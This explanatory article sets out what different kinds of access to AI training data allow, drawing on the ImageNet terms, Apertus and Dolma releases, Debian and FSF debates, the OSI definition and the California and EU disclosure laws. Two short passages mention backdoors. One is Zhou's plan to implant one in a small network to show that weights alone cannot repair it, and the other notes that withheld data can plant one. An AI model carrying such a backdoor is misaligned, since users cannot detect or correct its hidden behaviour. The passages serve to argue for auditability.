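# What access to AI training data means, and what each kind of access makes it possible to check

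## What training data is, and four things a person may be allowed to do with it

Training data is everything that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learned from, in the form its developers used for training. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns mostly from text: web pages, books, computer code and, in later stages, example conversations and judgements about which of two answers is better. An image classifier learns from labelled pictures. Developers differ in what they let outsiders do with this data. Some publish all of it, some publish a few paragraphs about it, and some publish nothing.

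Researchers, regulators and authors often ask for "access to training data" without agreeing on what the phrase covers. In early 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, was working on a definition of open-source AI. People on its public forum argued about whether the data has to come with the model. In the thread *Training data access*, one participant accepted that people can't understand or modify many AI systems without the data, then asked, "What does 'access to data' mean exactly and why is it necessary?"

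### From data to model

*Training data access* gives the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs run from Princeton and Stanford. The most popular part of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and great white shark. During training, a program feeds the network a batch of images, and the network outputs a probability for each class. The program compares those probabilities with the correct labels, adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to reduce the error, and goes on to the next batch.

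Anyone can download the trained network with one line of code from *Models and pre-trained weights*, a catalogue in PyTorch, a free software library for neural networks. PyTorch lists the file at 97.8 megabytes. It contains about 25.6 million parameters and none of the training images. The network runs without those images, so the model can be released without its data. An open-weight model has parameters that people can download, whether or not its training data is available. A fully open model also comes with its training code and training data.

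Language models go through more stages, each with its own data. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents every stage for a pair of fully open models from Swiss public institutions. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The first Apertus models trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the smaller of the two new models trained on roughly 4 trillion more, including images and audio converted into tokens. The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. The text part of the fine-tuning dataset has 3,707,851 examples.

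In the reinforcement learning stage, developers supply problems without answers to imitate. Xu and colleagues used 349,300 prompts, mostly tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics with a known solution or code with tests to pass. The smaller model wrote about a million attempts, and training reinforced the ones that passed. A further stage uses preferences, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. Developers have often paid people to make these judgements, but Apertus 1.5 used a language model instead. For each prompt, the best and worst of the answers written by 24 other models formed a pair, which gave 245,898 pairs.

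A good deal of modern training data is synthetic, meaning that a model wrote it, and some of it is created only during training. The smaller Apertus model, for example, never used the fixed set of pairs. It generated new answers during training, and a judge model ranked them immediately. A developer can share this kind of data only if they logged it during training. The datasets that Xu and colleagues list for release include the fine-tuning examples, the scored answers and the preference pairs, but not the million reinforcement learning attempts.

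The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar sequence for another fully open model: pre-training, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Anyone offered "the training data" should therefore ask which stages it covers.

### Source, corpus and order

Even within a single stage of training, "training data" can refer to several things. Pretraining text usually begins as a raw source, most commonly Common Crawl, which *AICC* (2025) describes as a continuously updated public repository of web snapshots with petabytes of HTML, the code of web pages. Developers turn some of this into a processed corpus by extracting the readable text, discarding pages that their filters rate poorly, removing duplicates and converting the rest into tokens. A training program then draws examples from the corpus in a particular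 order.

"We used Common Crawl" identifies the source but neither of the other two. The best evidence comes from Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026). *Beyond a Single Extractor* compares three extractors, the programs that extract text from HTML, using the same crawled pages and the same filtering procedure. Each extractor had already been used to build a well-known public corpus. Of the pages that passed the filter with at least one extractor, only 39% passed with more than one. In one setup, the same pool of pages yielded 193 billion tokens with one extractor and 124 billion with another. Models trained on the three versions got similar scores on general language benchmarks, so an outsider looking at scores would probably not have noticed the difference. But when Li and colleagues trained models on pages rich in tables, the choice of extractor changed accuracy on questions about tables by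 up to ten percentage points.

A statement about filtering, such as "we respected opt-outs", can be just as ambiguous, because it fits policies that remove very different amounts of data. Xu and colleagues excluded websites whose owners had told crawlers to stay away, which removed about 2% of one large collection of web pages with images. Keeping only sites that appear in a database of such opt-out notices would have removed about 96%.

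The name of a finished corpus doesn't always identify the exact data a model was trained on. *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) trained a family of language models on Dolma 3 Mix, a public corpus from the developers of the Olmo models. The web portion of that corpus has duplicate passages marked for removal but no instructions for removing them, so Oba and colleagues left them in. These passages appear in 14.3% of the web documents but make up only 1.63% of the text. The SwaFlow training data therefore differs from the corpus used to train Olmo, although both have the same name.

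Training data also has an order. The corpus that Oba and colleagues prepared has 6.35 trillion tokens, but most of their models trained on 2 trillion, so about two thirds of it was never used to train those models. If someone finds an alarming document in the corpus, the corpus alone doesn't show whether a given model trained on it. To settle such questions, Oba and colleagues released the data order as a separate item, made up of a seed (a starting number from which the code regenerates the whole order) and an index that links each training step to its documents. As a check, they took 170 sequences from eight points in training and traced every one back to documents that matched token for token.

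A published plan is a weaker substitute for such a record, because training runs can depart from their plans. Near the end of one phase of training the larger Apertus model, for example, some datasets ran out and the data mixture drifted from its target.

The order of the training data also affects the model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that data from later in training has more influence on behaviour, which matters to anyone trying to find which examples caused a particular behaviour. The effect of order is strong enough to identify which training run a model came from. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compared the probability a model assigns to each of its training examples with the example's position in the run. The two correlated clearly for the model trained in that order,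 but the correlation was close to zero for a sibling model trained separately on a version of the same text in a different order. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after a model is fine-tuned on six datasets in turn, its internal activations still reveal the sequence, and that further training on a mixture of all six does not erase this information.

Image models have the same problem in a milder form. The standard ImageNet training set has not changed since 2012, but its name doesn't specify how a particular model was made. PyTorch offers two versions of ResNet-50 labeled ImageNet-1K, one of which classifies 76.1% of test images correctly and the other 80.9%.

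### Four acts, with description below them

Suppose now that everyone agrees on which data they are talking about. "Access" can still mean at least four things, depending on what a person wants to do:

- *Inspection* is reading, searching or querying the data where its holder keeps it, without taking a copy away.
- *Download* is obtaining a full copy, on which one can run any computation.
- *Redistribution* is passing copies on to others, which takes both the right and the practical means.
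- *Modification* is changing the data (removing, adding or reweighting examples) and training a model on the changed version.

A description provides less than any of these. It is a written account of the data's sources, size, selection and processing, without the data itself. A participant in *Training data access* distinguished an obligation to make data available from an obligation to disclose what it is. Making data available is often hard. In federated learning, for example, a model trains on data that stays on many separate devices, so there may be no dataset to hand over. The participant argued that a developer can always disclose what the data is at some level of detail.

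ImageNet falls somewhere in the middle. To get the full collection, a researcher must accept the terms on ImageNet's *Download* page and either log in or request access. The terms limit use to non-commercial research and education, and they also bind the researcher's employer if it is a company. The researcher may share the images with colleagues only if they first accept the same terms, and the two universities can end the access at any time. A copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, is available only to visitors who share their contact details and agree to those terms. ImageNet also forbids sharing the links to its 2017 competition files: "You will NOT distribute the above URL(s)."

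A researcher who signs can inspect the images, download them, delete a class and train ResNet-50 again, but can't post the altered dataset for others to check. The forum participant who brought up the example found ResNet-50 very easy to reproduce and study despite the signing requirement, and proposed roughly this kind of "open access" as a middle ground. With Apertus 1.5, by contrast, the datasets are open for download, but users who want the final weights must complete a form that records their agreement to an acceptable-use policy.

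Permission to do one of the four things doesn't always include permission to do the others. ImageNet's terms, for example, allow modification but restrict redistribution. A person can also modify data without downloading it. A data holder could let an outside researcher submit a job such as "remove every document from these sites and train again", run it inside the holder's secure environment, and send back only the new model or its test scores. The researcher would have changed the data and retrained on it without holding a copy, and perhaps without reading any of it.

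Real arrangements can also combine these kinds of access or fall between them. Yacine Jernite describes several in Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* (2023). Google first released C4, a web corpus, as a script for building it. A well-resourced group could run the script and get a close match to the original, which amounts to a download, but for everyone else the script was a very detailed description. LAION, a dataset for image models, consists of captions and web addresses, so users have to fetch the images themselves. The full ROOTS corpus is available on request for specific research needs, but anyone can look up snippets with its public search tool, which redacts potentially sensitive details. The Stack, a collection of source code, requires users to keep their copies up to date so that removal requests take effect. This helps programmers who want their code removed, but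 it also means that the copy held by a user who follows the rules will gradually diverge from the data used to train earlier models.

### Permission and ability

Each act requires both legal permission and technical ability, and a person can have one without the other. The ImageNet training images are on a file-sharing site, in a listing titled *ImageNet LSVRC 2012 Training Set (Object Detection)* and credited to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues. The archive is 147.9 gigabytes, about 1,500 times the size of the ResNet-50 file, and anyone with the right software and enough disk space can try to copy it. The listing carries the same research-only terms, so a company that copied the images could use them to build a product but would not have permission to do so.

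Dolma 3 Mix is the opposite case. Its licence lets anyone pass it on with attribution, but it runs to trillions of tokens, and Oba and colleagues used up to 256 high-end processors to train on part of it. Most people have no means of using the right to modify such a corpus and train again. A university lab can exercise the same right with ResNet-50 without much trouble, because the model is small.

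Whoever grants access to a dataset may not own the rights to its contents. ImageNet's *News and updates* page states that the project does not own the copyright in the images and only compiles a list of pictures found on the web. A researcher who signs its access agreement therefore has permission from Princeton and Stanford, but the photographers keep whatever rights they had. A dataset's conditions may also apply to models trained on it. PyTorch warns that its pre-trained models may carry terms derived from the training dataset, and leaves users to determine whether their use is allowed.

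Sometimes the developer itself lacks permission to keep or share the data. A participant in *Training data access* noted that one of the exceptions in European Union copyright law lets developers copy works for data mining but keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires. On that reading, a developer could lawfully train on text that it may not store to show others. Another participant held that the freedom to study a model requires access to its data and the freedom to modify it requires redistribution of that data. Some lawfully trained models would then fail any definition that required these freedoms.

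### A finer scale

The four acts sort access by what the recipient may do, while *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts it by what the developer hands over. The paper then matches each resulting level to the purposes it can serve, and stresses that access to a dataset "is not binary".

| Level | What the developer provides | Nearest act |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size and sources; whether there is synthetic, personal or copyrighted material; cleaning steps | Description |
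| 1b. Supply chain information | How and from whom the data came; consent, licences and vendors; who labelled it and for what pay | Description |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no to the question whether a given document is in the data | Inspection, one item at a time |
| 2b. Subset access | Samples, a portion of the data, or the instructions that generated it | Inspection or download of a part |
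| 2c. Full data access | The entire dataset for one or more components of training, validation and testing | Depends on the terms |

The scale is most useful for its middle levels, which everyday language has few words for. Shen and colleagues point out that whether a membership query is feasible depends on how long and distinctive the passage is. A famous sentence may turn up in a thousand documents while the book it comes from is absent, and a system that only finds exact matches will miss a lightly edited copy. Samples show what the data looks like at each stage, but they don't reveal all the choices behind the rest of the data.

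The top of the scale makes few distinctions. Level 2c requires the whole dataset for "one or more" components, so a developer could publish all of its pretraining text, keep its fine-tuning examples and preference pairs secret, and still qualify. The level also doesn't distinguish between viewing the data in a reading room, downloading it, and having a licence to share it. ImageNet would count as 2c for a researcher who has signed the terms, but as little more than 1a for a member of the public who reads on the website that each class has between 732 and 1,300 training images. The scale has no level for data order, although without knowing the order, even someone who holds the full corpus may be unable to tell which documents a model was trained on.

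## The case for releasing the data itself

Some people want developers to publish their training data rather than only describe it. They argue mainly on grounds of software freedom, saying that users can't properly study or change the model they run without the data. Scientists who experiment on language models argue separately that not knowing what a model learned from limits what they can validly conclude about it.

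### From source code to training data

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) calls a program free if its users have four freedoms. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025) lists them: to run the program for any purpose (freedom 0), to study how it works and change it (freedom 1), to share copies (freedom 2), and to share their changed versions (freedom 3). Freedoms 1 and 3 require source code, the text that programmers write. A compiler translates source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run but people find very hard to read.

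Without a definition of source code, a developer could publish an unreadable file and call it source code. The FSF's GNU General Public License defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making modifications. The definition doesn't mention programming languages, so people can also ask what the preferred form is for a font, a photograph or a trained model.

In 2025 Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, debated a proposal on this question from one of its developers, Mo Zhou. The rationale that Debian published with it compares a model to the text editor Emacs. A compiler turns the file emacs.c into the program that people run, and training software turns training data into a model. By this comparison, the data and the training software together are the model's source code, and the weights are its binary. FOSS Force reports that the security expert Bruce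 Schneier and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, have also called training data the source code of a model. If they are right, an open-weight model under a free licence is like a freely licensed binary without source code, a comparison that one participant made in *Training data access*.

### Changing a model without its data

The analogy is weakest on how people make modifications, which is the point that matters for the definition. To change a compiled program, a programmer has to work out what the machine instructions do and then patch them, which is slow even for small changes. Nobody can read a model's weights either, but anyone with a suitable computer can modify them by training on new examples, without any of the original data.

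Sam Hartman, another Debian developer, built a rival proposal on this fact. *Proposal Alternative* (2025) argues that the model itself is often the preferred form, especially for language models, because training costs so much. LoRA, a common method of modifying a model, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which Hartman compared to the patch files that Debian already accepts. Hartman also doubted that people who had the original data would start from it. The Apertus developers, for example, had their own training data but added images and audio by training an existing model further.

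Zhou replies that fine-tuning can't make some changes, such as adding a new tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) to support another language, a longer context window (how much text a model can take in at once), a different way of encoding word positions, or a better architecture. The context window is a poor example, since Instella-MoE's developers lengthened theirs in a separate stage after pre-training. Architecture is a better example because weights trained for one design generally don't fit another.

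Removing something from a model is the strongest example. If a copyrighted work accidentally gets into the training data, a developer can delete the file and train again, but removing its influence from finished weights is hard. Zhou raised a similar problem with backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. In *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), Zhou planned to implant one in a small network using a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer, and then ask people who favour releasing weights to repair the network by editing its matrices. Further training might suppress such a backdoor, but someone who has only the weights can't search the training data for the examples that put it there.

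The preferred form therefore depends on the change. People who want to add an ability will usually start from the weights, while people who want to remove something or redesign the model may need data. Hartman's text has a useful rule for these mixed cases, which is that a form doesn't count as preferred if the original developers keep a better one private. *Back to basics*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, supports such a rule by arguing that recipients have less freedom to modify a program if its author can modify it more easily than they can. By that standard, a developer who cleans its data and retrains for each release should publish the data, even though outsiders can fine-tune the weights. The commenter admitted that the difference was academic at present, because they had no room to store a large training set and didn't want to pay for the computing.

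### Studying and modifying

One participant in *Training data access* argued that people need full access to the original data to study a model, for example to analyse its biases efficiently, but don't need permission to pass the data on. The participant also argued that people can make far fewer changes to a model if they can't redistribute the data. Much of the debate treats the four freedoms, which include studying and modifying, together rather than asking what data access each one requires.

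The claim about studying is persuasive, at least for questions about what went into the model. The claim about modification needs more argument, because a researcher bound by ImageNet's terms can still alter the data and retrain ResNet-50. However, the next person can't start from the altered version. Redistribution is therefore needed more for freedom 3, the freedom to pass on changed versions in a form that others can change again, than for modification by one person.

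The same participant objected to common practices such as making people sign terms of service before they see the data, and suggested that this "gatekeeping" should be unacceptable. That standard would rule out ImageNet's current arrangement, even for people who only want to study the data. The objection has some force when the holder can withdraw access at any time, as Princeton and Stanford can, because critics then depend on the goodwill of the institution they are criticizing. It is harder to apply to medical records, where the terms protect patients.

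### What the advocates ask for

The FSF said in a statement quoted by FOSS Force that a machine learning application is free only if all its training data, and the scripts for processing it, give users the four freedoms. It added that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold data such as personal medical records. The application would still be nonfree, but using it could be "ethically excusable" if it did a job vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. The software parts would have to be free, and users would have to be able to train the model further, retrain it from scratch, or both.

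This exception separates whether a system is free from whether people may use it. Stefano Zacchiroli, a former Debian project leader who has criticised the Open Source Initiative's definition for not requiring open data, shows why that matters in *Free/Open Source Software in the Era of AI Hype* (2025). He imagines a country whose public sector may use only free software, and an AI system that reliably saves lives but learned from data that nobody can publish. If the definition requires open data, the public sector can't use the system. Zacchiroli says this doesn't prove that the definition should be looser, and he is right, because the country could keep the strict definition and add an exception to its purchasing law.

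The FSF is more cautious about source code than Zhou, Perens or Schneier. In *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, presented at a conference in February 2025, Kooyman and Siewicz said that the parts of a system that aren't software have no equivalent of source code. They still held that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain from scratch, not just add to a finished model. They called the criteria a work in progress and had no deadline for finishing them. In *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a defender of the Open Source Initiative treated the FSF's position on source code as a fundamental point of agreement. The two organisations still draw different conclusions from it, as the Initiative accepts a detailed description in place of the data.

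Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that by April 2026 the FSF had a more concrete list of what users need: the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model, and the source code for training, testing and running it. A month earlier, according to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, the FSF had told the AI company Anthropic to give all of its training inputs to every user of its language model, after learning that the data apparently included a book whose copyright the FSF holds.

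The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free-software projects, describes an ideal rather than a minimum in *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024). Its committee began work in 2022, after Microsoft's GitHub announced Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, and the statement covers only assistants of that kind. The ideal assistant's training data would all be fully identified, publicly available on the internet and under a free licence. The assistant would also tell programmers when it had repeated part of its training data word for word, and help them add the right licence notice. People would use it only to write free software, a condition that would conflict with freedom 0 if a licence enforced it.

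Free licensing is a much stricter requirement than publication. Anyone may redistribute Dolma 3 Mix, the corpus that Oba and colleagues used, but the licence on the collection doesn't determine the rights in each web page. A participant in *Training data access* predicted that requiring free licences would leave only toy examples and research models, because nobody could train a good language model entirely on works known to be under free licences. Projects such as Apertus have since shown that developers can publish the data for large models, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because publishing web text doesn't put it under a free licence.

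### Debian's proposal

Debian had to turn these principles into a rule for accepting or rejecting files. The main section of its archive may contain only software that meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), and nonfree software goes in a separate section. Zhou's text, *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, would have kept a model out of main if its developers withheld the original training data or the training program, even if the weights had a free licence. It took no position on the nonfree section. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), eight developers seconded the proposal and discussion began on 21 April.

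Thorsten Glaser's stricter *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* would allow a model into main only if every work in its training data was available, open to audit and under a free licence. Debian would also have to be able to retrain the model with free tools and get an effectively identical result, though it wouldn't have to match bit for bit. Glaser also treated anything a generative model writes as a derivative of its training data, so code written with the help of a nonfree model could not enter main. geofft (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, called this hugely impractical, since many contributors to free software already used such tools. Glaser resubmitted the counter-proposal in February 2026, during a debate about AI-assisted contributions. That August, Debian decided to let contributors use generative AI responsibly,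 and Slashdot's *Debian Decides* quotes the resolution as leaving the copyright questions open.

Storage was one of the main objections to Zhou's proposal, which didn't say where the training data had to be stored. Some developers thought it would have to go into main as well, which would mean copying it to Debian's many mirror servers. Plessy, in *General Resolution*, replied that the free-software community could surely solve the problem for the models Debian already shipped, if it cared enough. That is plausible for the data behind small specialised models, but much less so for a corpus of trillions of tokens. In the short term, the rule would have saved space. The appendix that Debian published with the proposal acknowledged that almost no useful model would qualify, and listed as a benefit that the mirrors wouldn't have to carry models of 10 gigabytes or more.

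A more serious objection was that the rule might not change what people ran. Zacchiroli expected maintainers to change their packages to download a model from the internet on first use, or to give up on the packages. *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025) replied that downloading would cause problems for anyone who installs Debian on machines without an internet connection. Users who downloaded a model would still have had it without its data, and Debian would no longer have controlled where the model came from.

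Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May 2025, before any vote. Opponents had had too little time to prepare alternatives, and nobody knew which existing packages the rule would affect. Bícha (2025), in *General Resolution*, had raised the second problem and suggested a withdrawal. Zhou planned to scan the whole archive for files that might contain models. Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, also withdrew the rival text, which hadn't attracted enough supporters to go on the ballot. A vote might therefore have offered little choice. The withdrawal was a pause rather than a defeat for the principle, and Zhou (2025), in *withdrawing Proposal A*, expressed optimism and no thought of giving up.

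### What scientists can conclude without the data

The scientific argument for releasing data doesn't depend on whether data counts as source code. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) compares the conclusions that closed and open-weight models can support. People can use closed models only by sending text and reading the reply.

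| What a researcher wants to conclude | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| That some system can do a task at all | Yes | Yes |
| A one-off answer that people can check, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
| How well a model performs | Only in principle | Yes |
| How models compare | Only in principle | Yes |
| Why a model behaves as it does, judging from its behaviour | Only in principle | Yes |
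| Why a model behaves as it does, judging from its internals | No | Sometimes |

Closed models pose three problems for researchers. First, the provider can change the model without notice. After OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. Second, a researcher can't tell whether a result comes from the language model or from something added to it, such as hidden instructions, a filter or a web search. Third, a closed model returns only text, but many tests need the probabilities the model assigns to words. One such test gives a model a story about a camper who forgot a pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. It checks whether the model rates "leaves", which is unlikely but possible, as more probable than "water", which is impossible.

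Open weights solve all three problems, so most of this argument supports releasing weights rather than data. Michaelov and colleagues call for training data in two situations. One is research into how data shapes behaviour. This often needs some combination of the data, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and gradients (calculations of how an example would change the weights), so data alone is often not enough. Conclusions are stronger when researchers repeat the training from different random starting points.

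The other situation is train-test overlap, where the training data contains test questions or answers. With open weights, a researcher can measure a score reliably and anyone can repeat the measurement. But if the model may have seen the questions, the score doesn't show how it would do on new ones. Two models' scores can also differ only because one model saw more of the test. The table's "yes" for performance and comparison therefore applies to the measurement, but not to what researchers usually want to infer from it. Michaelov and colleagues recommend models with open data where possible, and name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM.

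### Exact data or similar data

Several of these purposes require the exact data. A researcher looking for test questions has to search the data the model was trained on, because finding none in a substitute wouldn't show that the original had none. The exact data is also needed to check whether a developer used code under a particular licence, to provide the Conservancy's notices about repeated text, and to reproduce a particular model. Zhou calls a model built from replacement data a "mimic" of the original, and such a model wouldn't meet Glaser's requirement of an effectively identical result.

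Similar data is often enough for building something new. A programmer who wants a different architecture or better support for another language needs a good corpus, but not necessarily the original. Scientists can also study how data affects behaviour in general by experimenting on a fully open model, although the results may not carry over to a model whose data is secret. How similar the data must be depends on the task. Li and colleagues found that the choice of extractor hardly affected performance on general benchmarks but did affect performance on questions about tables.

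A developer or an outsider who wants to remove a work from a model needs the exact training data to find the work and everything copied from it. They could then train a new model on the rest of that data or on a comparable corpus, and neither model would have learned from the work. Training on a comparable corpus would probably change other behaviour too, so people who relied on the old model would have to test the new one from the beginning.

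## The case for describing the data instead

The Open Source Initiative also asked what counts as the preferred form for modifying an AI system, but it settled on a looser rule than the free-software advocates did in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, published in 2024. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defines the preferred form as the software that turns raw data into tokens, the software that trains the system, the resulting parameters, and all the training data that the developer can legally share. For the rest, the developer must provide *data information*, a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

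The definition therefore does require some data. An earlier draft listed the datasets as optional, and people on the Initiative's forum criticised it for that. In version 1.0, what a developer must provide depends on the legal status of the data:

- *Open data* is data that anyone may copy, keep, change and pass on. The developer must share it.
- *Public data* is data that anyone can inspect while it stays online. The developer must say exactly where to find it, and must also describe it in case it disappears.
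- *Obtainable data* is data that other people can get, perhaps by paying. The developer must say where.
- *Unshareable data* is data that the developer can't share for reasons it can explain, such as personal information. The developer must describe it closely enough that, for example, a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

Outsiders can usually inspect data in the first three classes, and can often download it. For unshareable data, they have only a description.

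### Why the Initiative doesn't require all the data

The Initiative rejects the comparison between training data and source code. Programmers write the Linux kernel's source code, which others can read and reliably use to rebuild the binary. Nobody writes a language model's behaviour into its training data, and even the original developers struggle to repeat a training run. Volunteers who analysed existing systems for the Initiative rated the code for training and data processing as more important for modification than the data. This evidence only concerns modification, however, and the Initiative calls training data important for studying a system.

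The legal argument is stronger. Privacy law protects medical records, and much Indigenous knowledge has protections that are hard to reconcile with open licences. Laws that let a developer train on a work often don't let the developer republish it. Even public-domain works can be hard to share, because each country defines the public domain differently. A developer may be confident that a dataset is legal to use at home but unable to promise that it is legal for a recipient abroad. If the definition required developers to release all their training data, open-source developers could train only on open data, while their proprietary competitors could use other data too. The Initiative expects that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

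The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written about the earlier draft, uses the Pythia models as an example. They were trained on the Pile, a public corpus that appeared legal to share in Japan, was the subject of a copyright lawsuit in the United States, and had an unclear status in the European Union. If open source status required sharing the training data, Pythia might qualify only in Japan. It would also have lost that status when the Pile went offline after the copyright allegation, even though its weights hadn't changed, and people who had built on it would have been unsure of their position. With good data information, a developer could replace the missing text with similar text and train an equivalent model.

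A strict rule is harder to apply to federated learning, which may leave no dataset to release. The Initiative would accept such a system if its developer released all the code and instructions, and if training on different data could produce an equivalent system. It reasons similarly about a model trained on posts licensed directly from Reddit, because another developer could take Reddit pages from Common Crawl instead.

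The Initiative also argues that openness invites lawsuits. It wrote that there were reasons to believe OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had trained on the same legally doubtful material as the Pile and Dolma, but that proving it would be much harder and more expensive. A developer that publishes its corpus gives potential plaintiffs the evidence, so a rule requiring publication burdens the developers who are trying to be open.

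Developers do risk being sued over their training data, but publishing data information instead of the data doesn't remove that risk. A list that names a collection of pirated books gives a plaintiff most of what they need, even if the books stay private. Shen and colleagues argue that full disclosure under California's disclosure law increases a developer's risk of being sued, so some developers may find it cheaper to break that law than to expose themselves to copyright or privacy claims. A description protects a developer from lawsuits only to the extent that it is vague, and the definition doesn't allow vagueness.

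Some people suggested replacing unshareable data with synthetic data, which the Initiative called expensive and untested at scale. Others wanted to apply the label only to systems in which every component is open. The Initiative answered that even the GNU project had made exceptions for system libraries when that led to more free software. That is a fair reply to people who reject any exception on principle, but a system library is usually a smaller part of a program than the data is of a model.

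### Judging whether a system is "substantially equivalent"

Critics object that nobody knows how to tell whether two systems are substantially equivalent. The Initiative's explanations give no way to measure it. Equivalence may also depend on the task. If someone rebuilt one of Li and colleagues' models with a different text extractor, the two versions might score almost the same on general benchmarks, but an accountant who used them to read tables might notice a difference.

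The Open Source Initiative's assessments of Falcon, a family of open-weight models from the United Arab Emirates, show how uncertain the standard is. In its post about the draft, the Initiative wrote that Falcon would fail even with a suitable licence because its developers hadn't shared data information. In its later answers, the Initiative listed Falcon among the models that would probably pass if they changed their legal terms. The requirements changed between the two, and the volunteers may have looked at different versions of Falcon, but a developer reading both would have trouble knowing how much detail is enough.

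Few people will settle such disputes by experiment, because rebuilding a large model costs too much. The Initiative doesn't settle them either, because it reviews legal documents, not individual AI systems. When volunteers tested the definition, five models or families passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. Those results provide little evidence about the controversial part of the definition. Pythia and OLMo were trained on public corpora, and T5 was trained on C4, for which Google released the script. A better test would be for an independent team to try to rebuild a system from the description of its data when most of that data can't be shared.

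The other objection is that the definition allows data to stay secret. A developer needs an explainable reason to withhold data, but no one is responsible for deciding whether the reason is good. Withheld data can also contain things the developer never noticed, such as test questions, private addresses or examples that plant a backdoor. Even an honest and thorough description can't include these. This matters more to someone who wants to know what is wrong with the existing model than to someone who wants to build a similar one.

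### California's twelve topics and the European template

Two laws now require descriptions of training data, and both ask for less than the Initiative does. California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. Under the statute, *Civil Code section 3111*, developers had to post documentation on their websites by 1 January 2026, and must do so again before each new release or substantial modification. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out what the "high-level summary" has to cover. Its twelve topics are:

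1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serves the system's purpose
3. how many data points there are, for which a range will do
4. what types of data they are
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent law protects any of the data, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
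9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the data
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The law exempts systems dedicated solely to security, systems for operating aircraft, and national security systems available only to federal bodies. It has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight models.

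The bill was stricter when introduced in January 2024. Shen and colleagues found that opponents complained about trade secrets, vague terms and technical feasibility. Committees then changed "a description" to "a high-level summary", allowed general ranges for the number of data points, and limited the bill to generative AI. The final law doesn't assign enforcement to a particular agency. California's attorney general can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue too, but they must show that the missing disclosure cost them money, and they can't collect the penalties.

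The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content of general-purpose models. The European Commission published a standard template in July 2025, and the duty took effect on 2 August. Enforcement began a year later, according to Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026). Shen and colleagues report that breaking the Act's transparency rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Large developers therefore have much more reason to worry about the European law.

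The template first covers the model and the overall data, with separate size ranges for text, images, audio and video. It then covers the sources: public datasets, licensed data, other private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else. The last part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. A standard form, which California lacks, makes it easier to compare companies and to notice when one hasn't answered a question.

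### What the companies have written

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's generative systems in five short paragraphs. The sources it lists are publicly available data, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The datasets contain trillions of tokens of text, images, audio and audiovisual content. Some of the data may be under copyright or include personal or aggregate consumer information. OpenAI has been collecting data since about 2018 and first used its datasets for development in 2021. The summary's only description of processing is that OpenAI uses various techniques to improve performance and accuracy, and it doesn't name any dataset, partner or website.

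According to Popular AI, xAI's summary also names broad groups, including public internet data, third-party material and user data. Shen and colleagues describe Google's statement as similarly brief. It covers all of Google's generative AI services, and in it Google acknowledges that the datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain consumer or personal information. Anthropic's was the most detailed of the three summaries Shen and colleagues examined, and included some information about how the company acquires and processes data. They judged none of the three specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

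These summaries rely heavily on the word "may". A developer that says its data may include copyrighted works is safe whatever the data contains, but an author can't learn from that statement whether the data includes a particular book. Shen and colleagues give a parallel from food labelling. After American law began requiring labels to disclose sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalised for reporting too much than too little.

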